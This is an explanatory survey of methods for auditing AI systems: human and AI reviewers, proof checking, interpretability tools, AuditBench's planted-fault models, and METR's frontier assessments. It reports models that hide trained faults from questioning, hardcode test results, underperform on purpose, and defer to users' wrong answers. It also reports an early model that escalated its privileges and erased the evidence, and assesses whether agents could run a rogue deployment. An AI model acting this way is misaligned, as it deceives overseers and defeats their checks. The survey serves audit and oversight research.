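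The evaluators had three minutes, which isn't enough to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. With one of the reward signals, their error rate on the reading task rose from 43 to 58 percent, which is worse than chance. The models were also small and are now several generations old. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training on approval can weaken a plausibility check, but a poor guide to how often a current model would fool a careful expert.

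*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the problem could get worse when AI systems do research. Training on human feedback selects for work that looks correct, so the errors that remain are the ones reviewers tend to miss. These errors may also differ from the human errors that reviewers have learned to look for. The paper argues for this effect without measuring it, but the practical lesson for auditors is that a reviewer's past success with human work may not carry over to AI work.

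### What expert reviewers catch

Experts also miss many errors when the standard is a matter of judgement. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system that rates teaching videos. Experts checked its ratings after researchers had changed some of them to be wrong. The experts caught 44 percent of these planted errors and objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. They caught 29 percent of the two-point errors and 55 percent of the four-point errors.

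If an AI system gives 1,000 ratings, 100 of them wrong, reviewers performing at these rates would approve 866, of which 56 would be wrong. The error rate would fall from 10 percent among all ratings to about 6.5 percent among approved ones, but the reviewers would also flag 90 correct ratings as wrong. Review may still be worth doing, but an auditor shouldn't treat the reviewers' approval as ground truth.

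Reviewers do much better with an exact standard and good working conditions. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, collected 5,062 mathematical proofs written by language models. Thirteen judges graded them, all of whom had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of their country's selection for it. They had written guidelines and, where available, official solutions. Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs independently, and they agreed 90.4 percent of the time. If each judge errs with probability p, independently of the other, they agree with probability

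(1 − p)<sup>2</sup> + p<sup>2</sup>

Setting this equal to 0.904 gives an error rate of about 5 percent. But this assumes that judges are as likely to reject a good proof as to accept a bad one, whereas most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. If all the mistakes were overlooked errors, and 57 percent of the proofs were flawed (the share in the collection), each judge would have missed about 9 percent of the flawed ones. Even this is probably too low, because an error subtle enough to fool one judge is more likely to fool the other, and errors that both miss don't show up as disagreements.

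An auditor looking for signs of uncertainty in the models' incorrect solutions would have found very few. More than 1,700 incorrect solutions contained only 114 statements that the model couldn't solve the problem, and all but five of those came from OpenAI's o3. Fluent writing can also distract reviewers from the content. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators had trouble detecting logical contradictions and seemed to respond more to how natural an answer sounded than to whether it was accurate.

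Ordinary review misses many mistakes in research papers. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers ran an AI checker on 60 published papers about AI and examined each of the 316 mistakes it reported. They confirmed 263, or more than four per paper, and considered 86 of them more substantive. In a separate test, the checker found only 60 percent of planted errors, so the papers probably contained other mistakes.

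AI reviewers could therefore help human ones, but their quality varies widely. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the strongest systems detected 57 to 73 percent of the subtlest errors that researchers had inserted into scientific papers, while the weakest detected less than 5 percent of even the blatant ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions of information Litvak had deleted. A missing step may be hard to notice because the text around it can still read well. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a system could have scored well by flagging everything.

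### Grading the answer and grading the steps

Developers face the same choice between results and steps when they train a model. Outcome supervision gives the model feedback only on its final answer, while process supervision gives it feedback on each step of its reasoning. *ProofGap* (2026), which introduces a test of step-by-step mathematical reasoning, cites earlier work in which process supervision was more effective. Process supervision takes more work, because someone or something has to judge every step.

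An auditor mainly needs to know how often a right answer comes with flawed reasoning, and in 2025 this could be true of nearly all of a model's right answers. On the inequality problems in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), Grok 3 mini gave the right answer 71.5 percent of the time, but only 6 percent of its solutions had both the right answer and sound steps. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites an analysis of 455 olympiad problems by Mahdavi and colleagues. When OpenAI's o1 had the right final answer, its whole solution was correct only 12.5 percent of the time, and for three other models the figure was zero.

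Part of such a gap comes from how strict the standard is. If a proof has 20 steps and each is 95 percent likely to be right, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 are right is only 36 percent. A grader who requires every step to be correct will therefore fail many solutions that are mostly sound.

The gap between correct answers and valid proofs also varies between models with similar scores. Dekoninck and colleagues took 112 competition problems and had judges read the proofs behind the correct answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 were about equally accurate on final answers. Also requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini's score by about 8 percent and o3's by almost 30 percent, a difference that a buyer comparing only the answers would have missed.

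More recent models seem to do better. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs* reports that the gap shrinks for the best and largest models. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), experts passed 86.4 percent of Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs of university-level mathematics and 76.8 percent of GPT-5 Pro's. In some fields, such as analysis, the models often had high average scores but lower pass rates, because their proofs were almost correct. The high averages are encouraging, but reviewers are most likely to overlook a flaw when a proof is almost correct.

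Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, measured a different gap on newer models. They looked for right answers that a model reached by taking a shortcut at an essential step, such as guessing a formula from memory or trying values until one fitted. Eleven models solved hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and other AI models judged whether each solution used a shortcut. The table compares some of their results with those for the inequality problems.

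| Model | Test | Right answer | Right answer that also passed the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | Inequalities, all steps sound | 71.5% | 6.0% |
| o1 | Inequalities, all steps sound | 62.5% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Hard science problems, no shortcut | 48.1% | 38.0% |
| Kimi K3 | Hard science problems, no shortcut | 46.9% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Hard science problems, no shortcut | 44.0% | 40.4% |
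| Claude Opus 4.8 | Hard science problems, no shortcut | 34.0% | 26.0% |

The two tests check different things, since a solution can avoid shortcuts and still contain a mistake. The smaller gaps in the lower rows therefore don't prove that reasoning has improved.

Ren and colleagues call their shortcut rates lower bounds because the AI judges missed 39 percent of the shortcuts that human experts identified. But the judges also flagged 17 percent of the solutions that the experts considered clean. If these error rates held for every model, the judges would overstate shortcut use wherever the true rate was below about 30 percent, which could include several of the better models. The false alarm rate isn't constant, though, since the judges flagged only 2.2 percent of solutions to easy problems.

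A shortcut can also be a good reason to believe an answer. In one example from Ren and colleagues, the problem gives a 32-digit number that is the product of six consecutive primes and asks for the primes. The model estimated their size, tested nearby numbers and found six primes whose product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the model skipped the intended number theory. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so six primes with the right product must be the answer. An auditor should therefore accept the solution as evidence that the answer is right, but not as evidence that the model can do number theory.

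Shortcuts matter more when the auditor wants to predict performance on new problems. Ren and colleagues told three models not to use shortcuts and let them decline a problem they couldn't solve properly. With the strictest wording, the share of right answers fell from 41.5 to 33.3 percent, and the models declined 22.5 percent of the problems. The share of right answers reached without a shortcut fell only from 34.7 to 31.3 percent. This suggests that the models mostly couldn't properly solve the problems on which they had used shortcuts, so their original score overstated how well they would do on problems where guessing doesn't work.

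### Checking whether the steps support the conclusion

Auditors in hiring and insurance often don't know the right answer, but they can still check whether a system's reasoning supports its conclusion. Suppose an insurer's system writes that the policy covers emergency surgery and that the operation was an emergency, but then refuses the claim. An auditor can tell without the patient's records that the stated reasons don't support the refusal.

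Chang and Geng (2026), in *RAudit*, tested this kind of check by having one language model audit another. The auditing model reads the reasoning and the conclusion but is not given the correct answer. It scores whether the conclusion follows, whether each claim has evidence, whether the reasoning considers alternatives, and whether causal claims rest on more than correlation.

In the first experiment, models attempted 500 school mathematics problems while a confident user suggested a wrong answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99.4 to 95.4 percent under this pressure and recovered to 98.0 percent after a firmly worded audit. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 96.2 to 90.2 percent and recovered to 96.6 percent. In one case Llama correctly worked out that 20 plus 25 is 45, then gave the user's answer of 50. The auditing model flagged the contradiction, and Llama corrected its answer.

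It is hard to say how much of the recovery came from checking the steps. In the Llama example, the auditing model's message also included an instruction to re-verify the answer without giving priority to hints, which might have helped even if nobody had read the reasoning. Chang and Geng compared audited answers with a single unaudited attempt, but a second attempt with the same instruction and no audit would have been a better comparison. The wording of the audit could also introduce errors. In another case, a polite message from the auditing model included a question about whether the user's wrong figure meant that a setup fee was missing. Claude's next response dropped its correct answer and included a made-up fee to account for the difference.

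The second experiment used 1,000 questions about cause and effect, and its results were worse. The auditing model detected between 77 and 91 percent of the errors, depending on the model under audit, but about half of the detected errors remained after the models revised their answers. The models also gave up between 21 and 32 percent of their correct answers. Only two of the five improved by a statistically significant amount. Detection matters more than correction to an auditor, whose job is to find faults. But a check can detect most errors while also flagging many correct answers, so an auditor needs the false alarm rate to interpret the detection rate.

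The result also depended on which model judged the answers. Chang and Geng had GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2 assess the same responses. Claude had corrected 30 more answers than it had spoiled according to GPT-4o, but had spoiled 11 more than it had corrected according to GPT-5.2. An auditor who uses an AI judge therefore still needs cases with known answers to test the judge first.

In 51 of the questions about causes, no model answered correctly under any version of the audit. The reasoning was well organised and supported the conclusion, but the conclusion was wrong. The insurer's system could fail in the same way. If it wrongly stated that the operation was not an emergency, refusing the claim would follow logically, and only someone who checked the medical records could find the mistake.

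### When the written steps are not the cause

Even when a model's stated reasoning has no errors, it may not be how the model reached its answer, as with Claude's account of its own addition. In Chen and colleagues' 2025 experiment, reasoning models usually failed to mention the hints they had used. The researchers asked each model the same question with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change, so a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned it.

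Someone reading a chain of thought that left out the hint would see only an argument for the chosen answer. A careful reader might find a bad step in that argument if the hinted answer was wrong, but there might be no bad step to find if it was right. Many audited decisions have no single right answer, and a fluent model can write a reasonable case for hiring either of two good candidates. An auditor can't tell from that case whether the candidates' ages influenced the choice.

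Chen and colleagues detected the hint's influence by changing the input and watching the output, which is a form of paired test. So outcome testing can reveal an influence that checking the written steps would miss. But the auditor has to suspect the influence beforehand, and reading the steps sometimes reveals one that nobody suspected. Llama, for example, wrote that it was changing its total to agree with the user, so no paired test was needed to detect that influence.

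The experiment probably overstates the problem for harder tasks. Copying a hinted answer takes no reasoning, and chains of thought may be more faithful when a task requires them. But fewer tasks may require them as models learn more. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs* quotes an earlier study in which the gap between correct answers and correct reasoning grew with model size, possibly because larger models could already recall the answers. Its own results for newer models show the opposite, so the trend isn't settled.

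Whether unfaithful reasoning matters depends on what the stated steps are used for. A valid proof establishes its theorem even if the model reached the theorem another way, because anyone can check the proof without knowing where it came from. But the stated reasons for rejecting a job applicant, even if they are true and sensible, don't show equal treatment if the system would have overlooked them in a younger applicant.

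### Proofs that a computer can check

Even in mathematics, experts can accept a plausible but flawed argument for years. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that started from the smallest map that would need five colours. Such a map must contain a region with at most five neighbours. Merging that region with some of its neighbours gives a smaller map, which needs at most four colours. Kempe then put the region back and freed a colour for it by swapping pairs of colours along chains of regions around it. His method fails for some regions with five neighbours, because one swap can disrupt the chain needed for another. Gonthier's *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem* recounts that it took ten years for anyone to notice the missing cases and almost a century to repair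 the proof.

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed a proof of the four-colour theorem by having a computer go through about a billion cases, more than any person could check. Some mathematicians doubted that the programs were correct, and readers found several small errors in the roughly 10,000 cases analysed by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that believing the theorem now required evidence that the computer was reliable, so mathematics had become partly an experimental science. Tyler Burge replied in 1998 that mathematicians already rely on memory when they work through a long proof, without first testing it experimentally. He argued that they can rely in the same way on a program that carries out their own reasoning, unless they learn that the computer is faulty.

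Burge's reply works for Appel and Haken's program, because they knew what it did at each stage, but not for a neural network. If a network had classified thousands of test maps correctly and then classified every remaining case as colourable with four colours, its record would be good evidence, of the kind that counts under computational reliabilism, but it would not be a proof.

Gonthier removed most of the remaining doubt about the theorem by writing the whole proof in a formal language and running it through Coq, a program that checks whether every step follows from the rules of logic. Nobody needs to review the proof's 60,000 or so lines for correctness. A reader does need to understand roughly 230 lines that define terms such as "map" and "real number", to confirm that the theorem is the intended one. The result still depends on the processor, the operating system, Coq and a compiler,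 but people use all of these for many other purposes and would probably have noticed a serious fault. Coq can also write out the logical steps for a different program to check.

With a checker of this kind, nobody needs to understand whatever wrote the proof. If a language model produces a formal proof too long for anyone to read, a mathematician who understands the checker and the statement of the theorem has good reason to accept the result. This holds even if the model has a hidden objective, such as deceiving its users, because a sound checker rejects any false step. The model could still prove a slightly different theorem from the one requested, so a person has to read the statement.

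Models have been worse at writing formal proofs than ordinary ones. Dekoninck and colleagues reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved almost 83 percent of a set of university competition problems in ordinary language, while the best specialised model they considered solved less than 19 percent formally. A system that combined several techniques had already reached 50 percent. *ProofGap* cites work in which several models wrote many good proofs in ordinary language but almost no successful formal ones for the same problems, often because they referred to library entries that don't exist. A proof checker immediately rejects a reference to an invented theorem, which a human reader could easily accept.

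Most decisions that auditors examine can't have a checker like this, because nobody can write down exactly what would make them correct. The rules of logic don't determine which applicant will be good at a job. Parts of a decision can sometimes be formalised. For example, a program could check that an insurer's system applied the right deadline and added up the costs correctly, but not whether an operation was medically necessary or whether the form describes what happened to the patient.

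## Whether looking inside finds faults that outside testing misses

Casper and colleagues give five reasons why black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms by their behaviour, replied in *Black box auditing is fine*, a February 2024 post on her blog, mathbabe. She called all five reasons wrong, although she accepted three of them as facts and denied only that they matter.

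### Whether harm occurs, and why it occurs

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box auditors can't try every input, so they have to guess which ones matter, and they tend to miss jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and backdoors (secret triggers planted in training). O'Neil replies that instead of guessing, she uses all the historical data she can get, from the company or through a regulator, to look at how the system treated actual people. She also considers understanding the system an unattainable goal, because even its programmers don't understand it.

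This is a good answer for an insurer's system that has already decided 100,000 claims, but not for a system nobody has used yet or a backdoor nobody has triggered. It also relies on more than black-box access, since getting the decision log requires the company's cooperation or a regulator's legal power. So O'Neil is partly defending a kind of audit that they weren't criticizing.

Casper and colleagues also warn that black-box results can mislead, because a system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning is biased. O'Neil answers that an auditor doesn't care about the reasoning as long as the system consistently passes a battery of tests. If a system treated men and women alike in every case it ever decided, it would be hard to name anyone its biased reasoning had harmed. But the auditor has seen only the cases so far, and biased reasoning is a reason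 to expect different results when the applicants change. O'Neil doesn't discuss companies that adjust their outputs to a known test. Past decisions offer some protection against this, because the company made them before it knew what the auditor would ask.

She agrees with the other three points: black-box access hides a system's separate components, explanations based on it are unreliable, and it gives little help with repairs. But she thinks none of this is an auditor's job. If software from the American health company Optum treats black patients badly, the auditor only needs to show that, and engineers can look for the cause. An auditor who was also paid for repairs would have a motive to find problems, or to find only the fixable ones. She says explanations of how an algorithm "thinks" are almost always nonsense.

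O'Neil is mainly concerned with equal treatment of groups, and to some extent with good average performance, in systems that sort people and leave a record. Casper and colleagues worry more about rare serious failures and hidden objectives in general-purpose models. Both are probably right about the cases they consider. But in 2024 much of the argument for white-box access rested on what white-box tools might do, and it was unclear how often an auditor using them would find a fault that outside tests had missed.

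### AuditBench: 56 models with planted faults

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models to have known faults of 14 kinds and measured how often an AI investigator could identify them. One model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, another gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic, and another cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into the code.

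All the models started as Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each fault into four of them. Two learned it from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other two learned it from 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had observed the behaviour. The researchers then trained every model not to confess when questioned. One model in each pair had a milder version of this training, and the other had a harsher version called KTO, which also used earlier confessions as examples of what not to write.

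The investigator was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under investigation and set that model's standing instructions, and in most tests it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the fault, and a separate model judged whether any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigation 16 times for each model with each of 13 sets of tools, or 896 times per set.

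| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Outside | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | Outside | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | Outside | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the answer, with a helper | Outside | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri | Outside | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Inside | 22.3% |

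In text completion, the investigator gives the model the beginning of a text to continue, without the chat format. An ordinary chatbot customer can't do this, but it doesn't require seeing the model's internals. In another test, a model had to write the user's side of a conversation. The model that flatters Anthropic researchers invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the investigator knew what to check. None of the tools for looking inside the model helped find this fault.

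The inside tools did best on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, where the average success rate across five inside tools was 46.9 percent, compared with 40.2 percent for chat alone. On models that had learned from conversations, with the same milder training, the success rate was about 34 percent with inside tools and with chat alone. After the harsher training, the success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower for investigators with inside tools than for those with chat alone.

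The 58.0 percent for text completion is an average of very different results. The tool found 86.6 percent of the faults in document-trained models with milder training and 82.6 percent in those with harsher training. The four groups are the same size, so its average on the conversation-trained models must have been only about 31 percent. A model trained on documents about its own fault will probably write similar documents when continuing a text, so the tool may partly be recovering the training material. On the hardest group, which learned from conversations and had the harsher training, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

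AuditBench is therefore weak evidence that outside tools are better in general, but stronger evidence that the inside tools it tested gave an AI investigator little help. Several of its creators work at Anthropic, which has invested heavily in inside tools, so they had no obvious reason to make those tools look bad.

### Evidence that an investigator fails to use

Some tools produced good evidence but didn't raise the success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and found three reasons for it.

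The investigator often didn't use the tool, or used it badly. When it had to write its own prompts for text completion, it never tried the tool in two-thirds of the runs. It succeeded in only about 15 percent of runs at finding the faults that the helper's prompts reliably exposed. When it could choose the first words of an answer, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway.

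Other tools misled the investigator. Steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have, which the investigator then pursued. Transcripts from Petri, the automated tool that tests models in invented scenarios, caused a similar problem. Investigators who read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those without them, and half of them tested ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. They found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without the summaries, but found an undisclosed concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60.

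An investigator can have relevant evidence and still not know what to suspect. In the model that cheats on programming problems, a sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming. The investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The same thing happened with evidence from outside the model. Petri's summaries described one model's actual fault, which was growing more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the investigator mistook this for flattery.

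A more capable investigator might do better, and so might people. In an earlier experiment that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, three of four human teams uncovered the hidden objective of a model trained to exploit the scoring models used in its training. But a developer who reports that a tool "reveals" hidden behaviour may have shown only that the evidence is somewhere in the tool's output, and an audit also needs someone to recognise that evidence.

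### Newer tools and a changed ranking

The ranking of tools in *AuditBench* depends heavily on how well each one was built. Honesty steering ranked last there. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a rebuilt version that steers differently and uses new examples to find the "honesty" direction in the model's activity. On the document-trained models, the investigator found 83 to 91 percent of the faults with the rebuilt tool, compared with 35 to 39 percent with the original. The rebuilt tool did about as well as text completion on the same models. The comparison leaves out the conversation-trained models, on which most tools had failed.

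Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to make models describe their own faults. They first trained hundreds of copies of a model, each with a different known behaviour. They then trained one small add-on, called an adapter, that makes any of these copies report its behaviour when asked. An auditor can attach the adapter to a suspect model derived from the same original model and question it, but this requires access to the suspect model's weights.

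AuditBench's investigator succeeded 59 percent of the time with the adapter, and Shenoy and colleagues report 53 percent with the next best tool. Sheshadri and colleagues now report 58.0 percent with text completion, so the adapter's lead may be only one percentage point. The adapter was more impressive on two models that AISI had trained to underperform on purpose and that ten earlier methods had failed to identify reliably. It described some kind of deliberate underperformance in 33.0 percent of its answers about them, compared with 15.8 percent for similar models without this fault. An auditor with one suspect model could treat such a rate as a reason to investigate, but couldn't conclude from it that the model underperforms on purpose.

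Shenoy and colleagues also tested the adapter on a Llama-based replication of the hidden-objective experiment. The model had 52 habits that exploited the biases of its scoring models. Its answers described 16 of them with the adapter and two without it, but never mentioned the objective behind them all, which was to get high scores. An outside test could check each habit once someone had named it, so the adapter is useful for deciding what to test. But it gave no direct evidence about the objective itself, which an auditor would need to support a claim that a model has no hidden objective.

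### What planted faults cannot show

Researchers plant faults in models so that they know what an audit should find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the narrow training used to plant a fault changes only a small and fairly readable part of a model's internal representations. A fault that developed over the whole of training could be spread more widely and be harder to find from inside. It could also be easier to find from outside, since nobody would have trained the model specifically to conceal it. AuditBench can't show which effect matters more.

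Shenoy and colleagues have some evidence on the first possibility. For the two faults they tried, 22 and 26 percent of answers reported the fault when the model acquired it after the adapter was trained, compared with 8 and 10 percent when the model already had it before then. A fault from the model's original training would usually be there before the adapter was trained, because the auditor would have no faultless version of the model to start from.

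AuditBench's rules also make the task easier than a real audit. Every model has a planted fault, and the investigator knows this and gets ten guesses. Even a successful run usually includes several wrong guesses. A real auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and AuditBench can't measure false alarms on models without a planted fault because it includes none.

A success rate of 58 percent also doesn't provide much reassurance when an investigator finds nothing. Suppose one model in ten has a serious hidden fault, and a tool detects 58 percent of such faults and never raises a false alarm. A clean report then lowers the probability of a fault from 10 percent to about 4.5 percent.

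Tools that look inside a model have also found suspicious behaviour that nobody planted. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) studies models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. Anthropic has used these descriptions in pre-release audits. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, they indicated that the model was reasoning about a grader when neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that gave it more privileges on a computer, then removed the evidence. The descriptions characterised the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection.

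The Opus case is close to what Casper and colleagues hoped for, because nothing in the text would have alerted a reader. In the Mythos case, a reader could have seen the exploit and the clean-up in the record of the model's actions, and the description added a probable motive. Neither case gives an error rate. These descriptions often contain false claims, and there is no independent record of what a model was "really" doing.

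Bazzani and Mossing therefore built tests with known answers, using a small model, Qwen3-8B. A short final round of training that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones made the descriptions considerably more accurate. But none of their improvements helped determine whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They cite work by Karvonen and colleagues on predicting whether an edited prompt would change a model's behaviour, which a paired test can measure directly. Several methods that look inside the model, including these descriptions, were no better at this than using the transcript alone.

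Using a stronger model can sometimes make it unnecessary to look inside a weaker one. Qwen was better at identifying an essay writer's native language from descriptions of its own internal activity than from the essay, which suggests that it held information it couldn't report. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the essay, did much better than Qwen did with either source.

### Bias that a changed word does not reveal

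Input tests for bias depend on which words the auditor changes. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) instead tested for gender bias by changing models' internal activity. They removed the stated gender from 1,000 profiles of German loan applicants and asked the models whether each applicant was a good or bad credit risk. They then steered that activity in small steps from "masculine" to "feminine" and measured how the probability of a "bad" rating changed.

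They compared this with a paired test that changed only the stated gender. The results differed, so they tried another paired test, replacing the stated gender with first names that belong almost entirely to one sex in American birth records. The table gives women's probability of a "bad" rating minus men's, in percentage points, so a negative number means the model favoured women.

| Model | Stated gender changed | Steering | Strongly gendered names |
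|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.7 | −5.1 | −4.3 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.2 | −2.4 | −2.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.3 | −1.2 | −0.9 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | +1.1 | −3.7 | −1.8 |

For Llama, an auditor who changed only the stated gender would have reported almost no bias. Steering indicated more bias, and the test using names largely confirmed this. If those two tests are right, the gender-only test got the direction of the bias wrong for Fin-Llama3, a model adapted to finance. These results are good evidence that looking inside a model can show where an outside test is too weak, but they also show that a better outside test can find the same bias. An auditor following O'Neil's method might have found it without steering, provided the past applications included names.

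The steering numbers are not strictly comparable with the others, because their size depends on how the researchers scaled each step. They may also be larger than the effect in ordinary use. When the test included slightly less one-sided names, Llama's difference shrank from 4.3 to 1.3 points.

The results were harder to interpret when models had to convict or acquit a defendant from one remark. Saul-7B, a model adapted to legal text, convicted speakers of African American English about 3 points more often than speakers of mainstream white American English. Steering towards "black" gave a difference of about 20 points, but this fell to about 5 when Cyberey and colleagues derived the steering direction from a different set of texts. When the prompt stated the speaker's race, the model convicted black defendants about 15 points less often. Without a further test to decide between these figures,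 an auditor could say that race probably affects the model's verdicts, but could not say by how much, or always say in which direction.

Steering didn't produce signs of bias everywhere. In simulated university admissions and medical questions, most models showed differences of less than one point by either method.

### Information that does not reach the answer

An inside test can also make a system look better than it is. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B, a small general-purpose language model, on 400 patient cases in which doctors had identified 144 hazards needing urgent action. The model flagged 65 of the hazards, or 45.1 percent, but a probe trained on its internal activity distinguished hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982. The paper describes the difference as a 53-point gap between knowledge and action.

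The 53-point gap comes from subtracting one kind of measurement from another. The 45.1 percent is the share of hazards that the model flagged, whereas an AUC measures how well scores rank pairs of cases. The 45.1 percent was also calculated by a program that searched the answers for certain keywords, so it missed some valid warnings, such as advice to contact the patient's healthcare provider. With a better program, the figure rose to 72.9 percent. The probe would probably still find more hazards than the model flagged, but the gap would be much smaller.

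The probe's task may also have been easier than it seems. A doctor wrote half the cases, and 66 percent of those contained a hazard. The rest were real patient messages, and only 6 percent of them contained one. A probe that detected only whether a case was invented or real would therefore reach an AUC of about 0.83. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which also uses probes to look for errors that a model doesn't report, checks for surface clues by leaving one type of error out of the training data and testing the probe on that type. Training the clinical probe on the invented cases and testing it on the real ones would be a similar and informative check, though 12 real hazards are very few.

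The basic finding has some independent support. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) trained probes on three other small models to recognise which of 60 cases were emergencies, and obtained AUCs between 0.95 and 1.00. They also gave the models the same cases with instructions either to choose one of four letters or to answer freely. The probes did equally well under both instructions, but the smallest model was 17 points more accurate when it could answer freely, and another was 10 points less accurate. Inside the models, the difference was clearest near the point where they chose an answer, after they had processed the patient description.

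The format of a test can also cause most of the failures it records. Fraile Navarro and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models were right about an emergency asthma case between 0 and 24 percent of the time when they had to answer with a letter, and every time when they could answer freely. An auditor who used only the letter format would have reported a serious failure that patients typing ordinary questions might never encounter.

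A hospital that wants to know whether a model misses emergencies needs the outside test, with realistic questions and correct answers. An auditor who relied on the probe in the experiment by Basu and colleagues would have approved a model that missed at least a quarter of the hazards. The probe does suggest that the model's failures weren't caused simply by a lack of information, which matters to whoever has to fix them.

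The missed hazards were difficult to fix. Steering with the features most associated with hazards changed none of the model's decisions. The most successful method corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but undid 4 of the 65 correct detections. Basu and colleagues suggest instead using a probe as a separate alarm and having a person review the cases it flags. A hospital would have to test the alarm on its own patients, as it would any other diagnostic software.

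## Independent audits of the largest AI developers

Most of the experiments that looked inside models used small ones that anyone can download. An auditor of the most capable models (usually called frontier models) needs the developer's permission to do anything an ordinary customer can't. In December 2025 most outside evaluators still had only black-box access. Brundage and colleagues found that a company that shared more could strongly influence the timing and scope of the assessment and what the evaluator published.

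### What outside assessors received in 2026

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited chains of thought, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make it highly robust against security and monitoring.

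The reassuring part of this conclusion depends on what the agents were unable to do, so it provides little evidence about whether any of them had a hidden objective. It also becomes outdated as models improve, and METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, but any company could leave the pilot silently before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Companies could also remove non-public information, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the removal highly relevant to the conclusions. METR stands by those conclusions but says its need for good relations with the companies affected some of its decisions.

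An outside assessor can also check a developer's argument instead of its model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examines the part of an Anthropic risk report about the danger of models automating research. METR had five passages that Anthropic left out of the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. That access is enough to find gaps in the reasoning, but the assessor still depends on the company for many of the facts.

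### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much an auditor has taken on trust. The level measures confidence in the audit's conclusion, not the company's safety, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | When feasible (January 2026 estimate) |
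|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system through black-box access, plus chains of thought and word probabilities; some internal documents; a few key staff | Most of what the company states about itself | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several systems through grey-box access, with safeguards removed where needed; samples of training data and logs; records of decisions and incidents; staff from many departments | The samples are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
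| AAL-3, high | All models through white-box access; training data; internal communications about safety; anything else of concern | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, computer chips, and facilities at short notice | Nobody has an evasion technique that the designers of the checks have never heard of | Possibly late 2027 |

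An AAL-1 audit typically takes a few weeks to a few months, and Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that it costs $300,000 to $600,000. They call this level the peak of current practice because only a few recent assessments had reached it, including an earlier METR review of an Anthropic report on sabotage. An AAL-1 auditor can discover through standard tests that a system writes working attack code, but would probably miss that staff ignore a written safety procedure.

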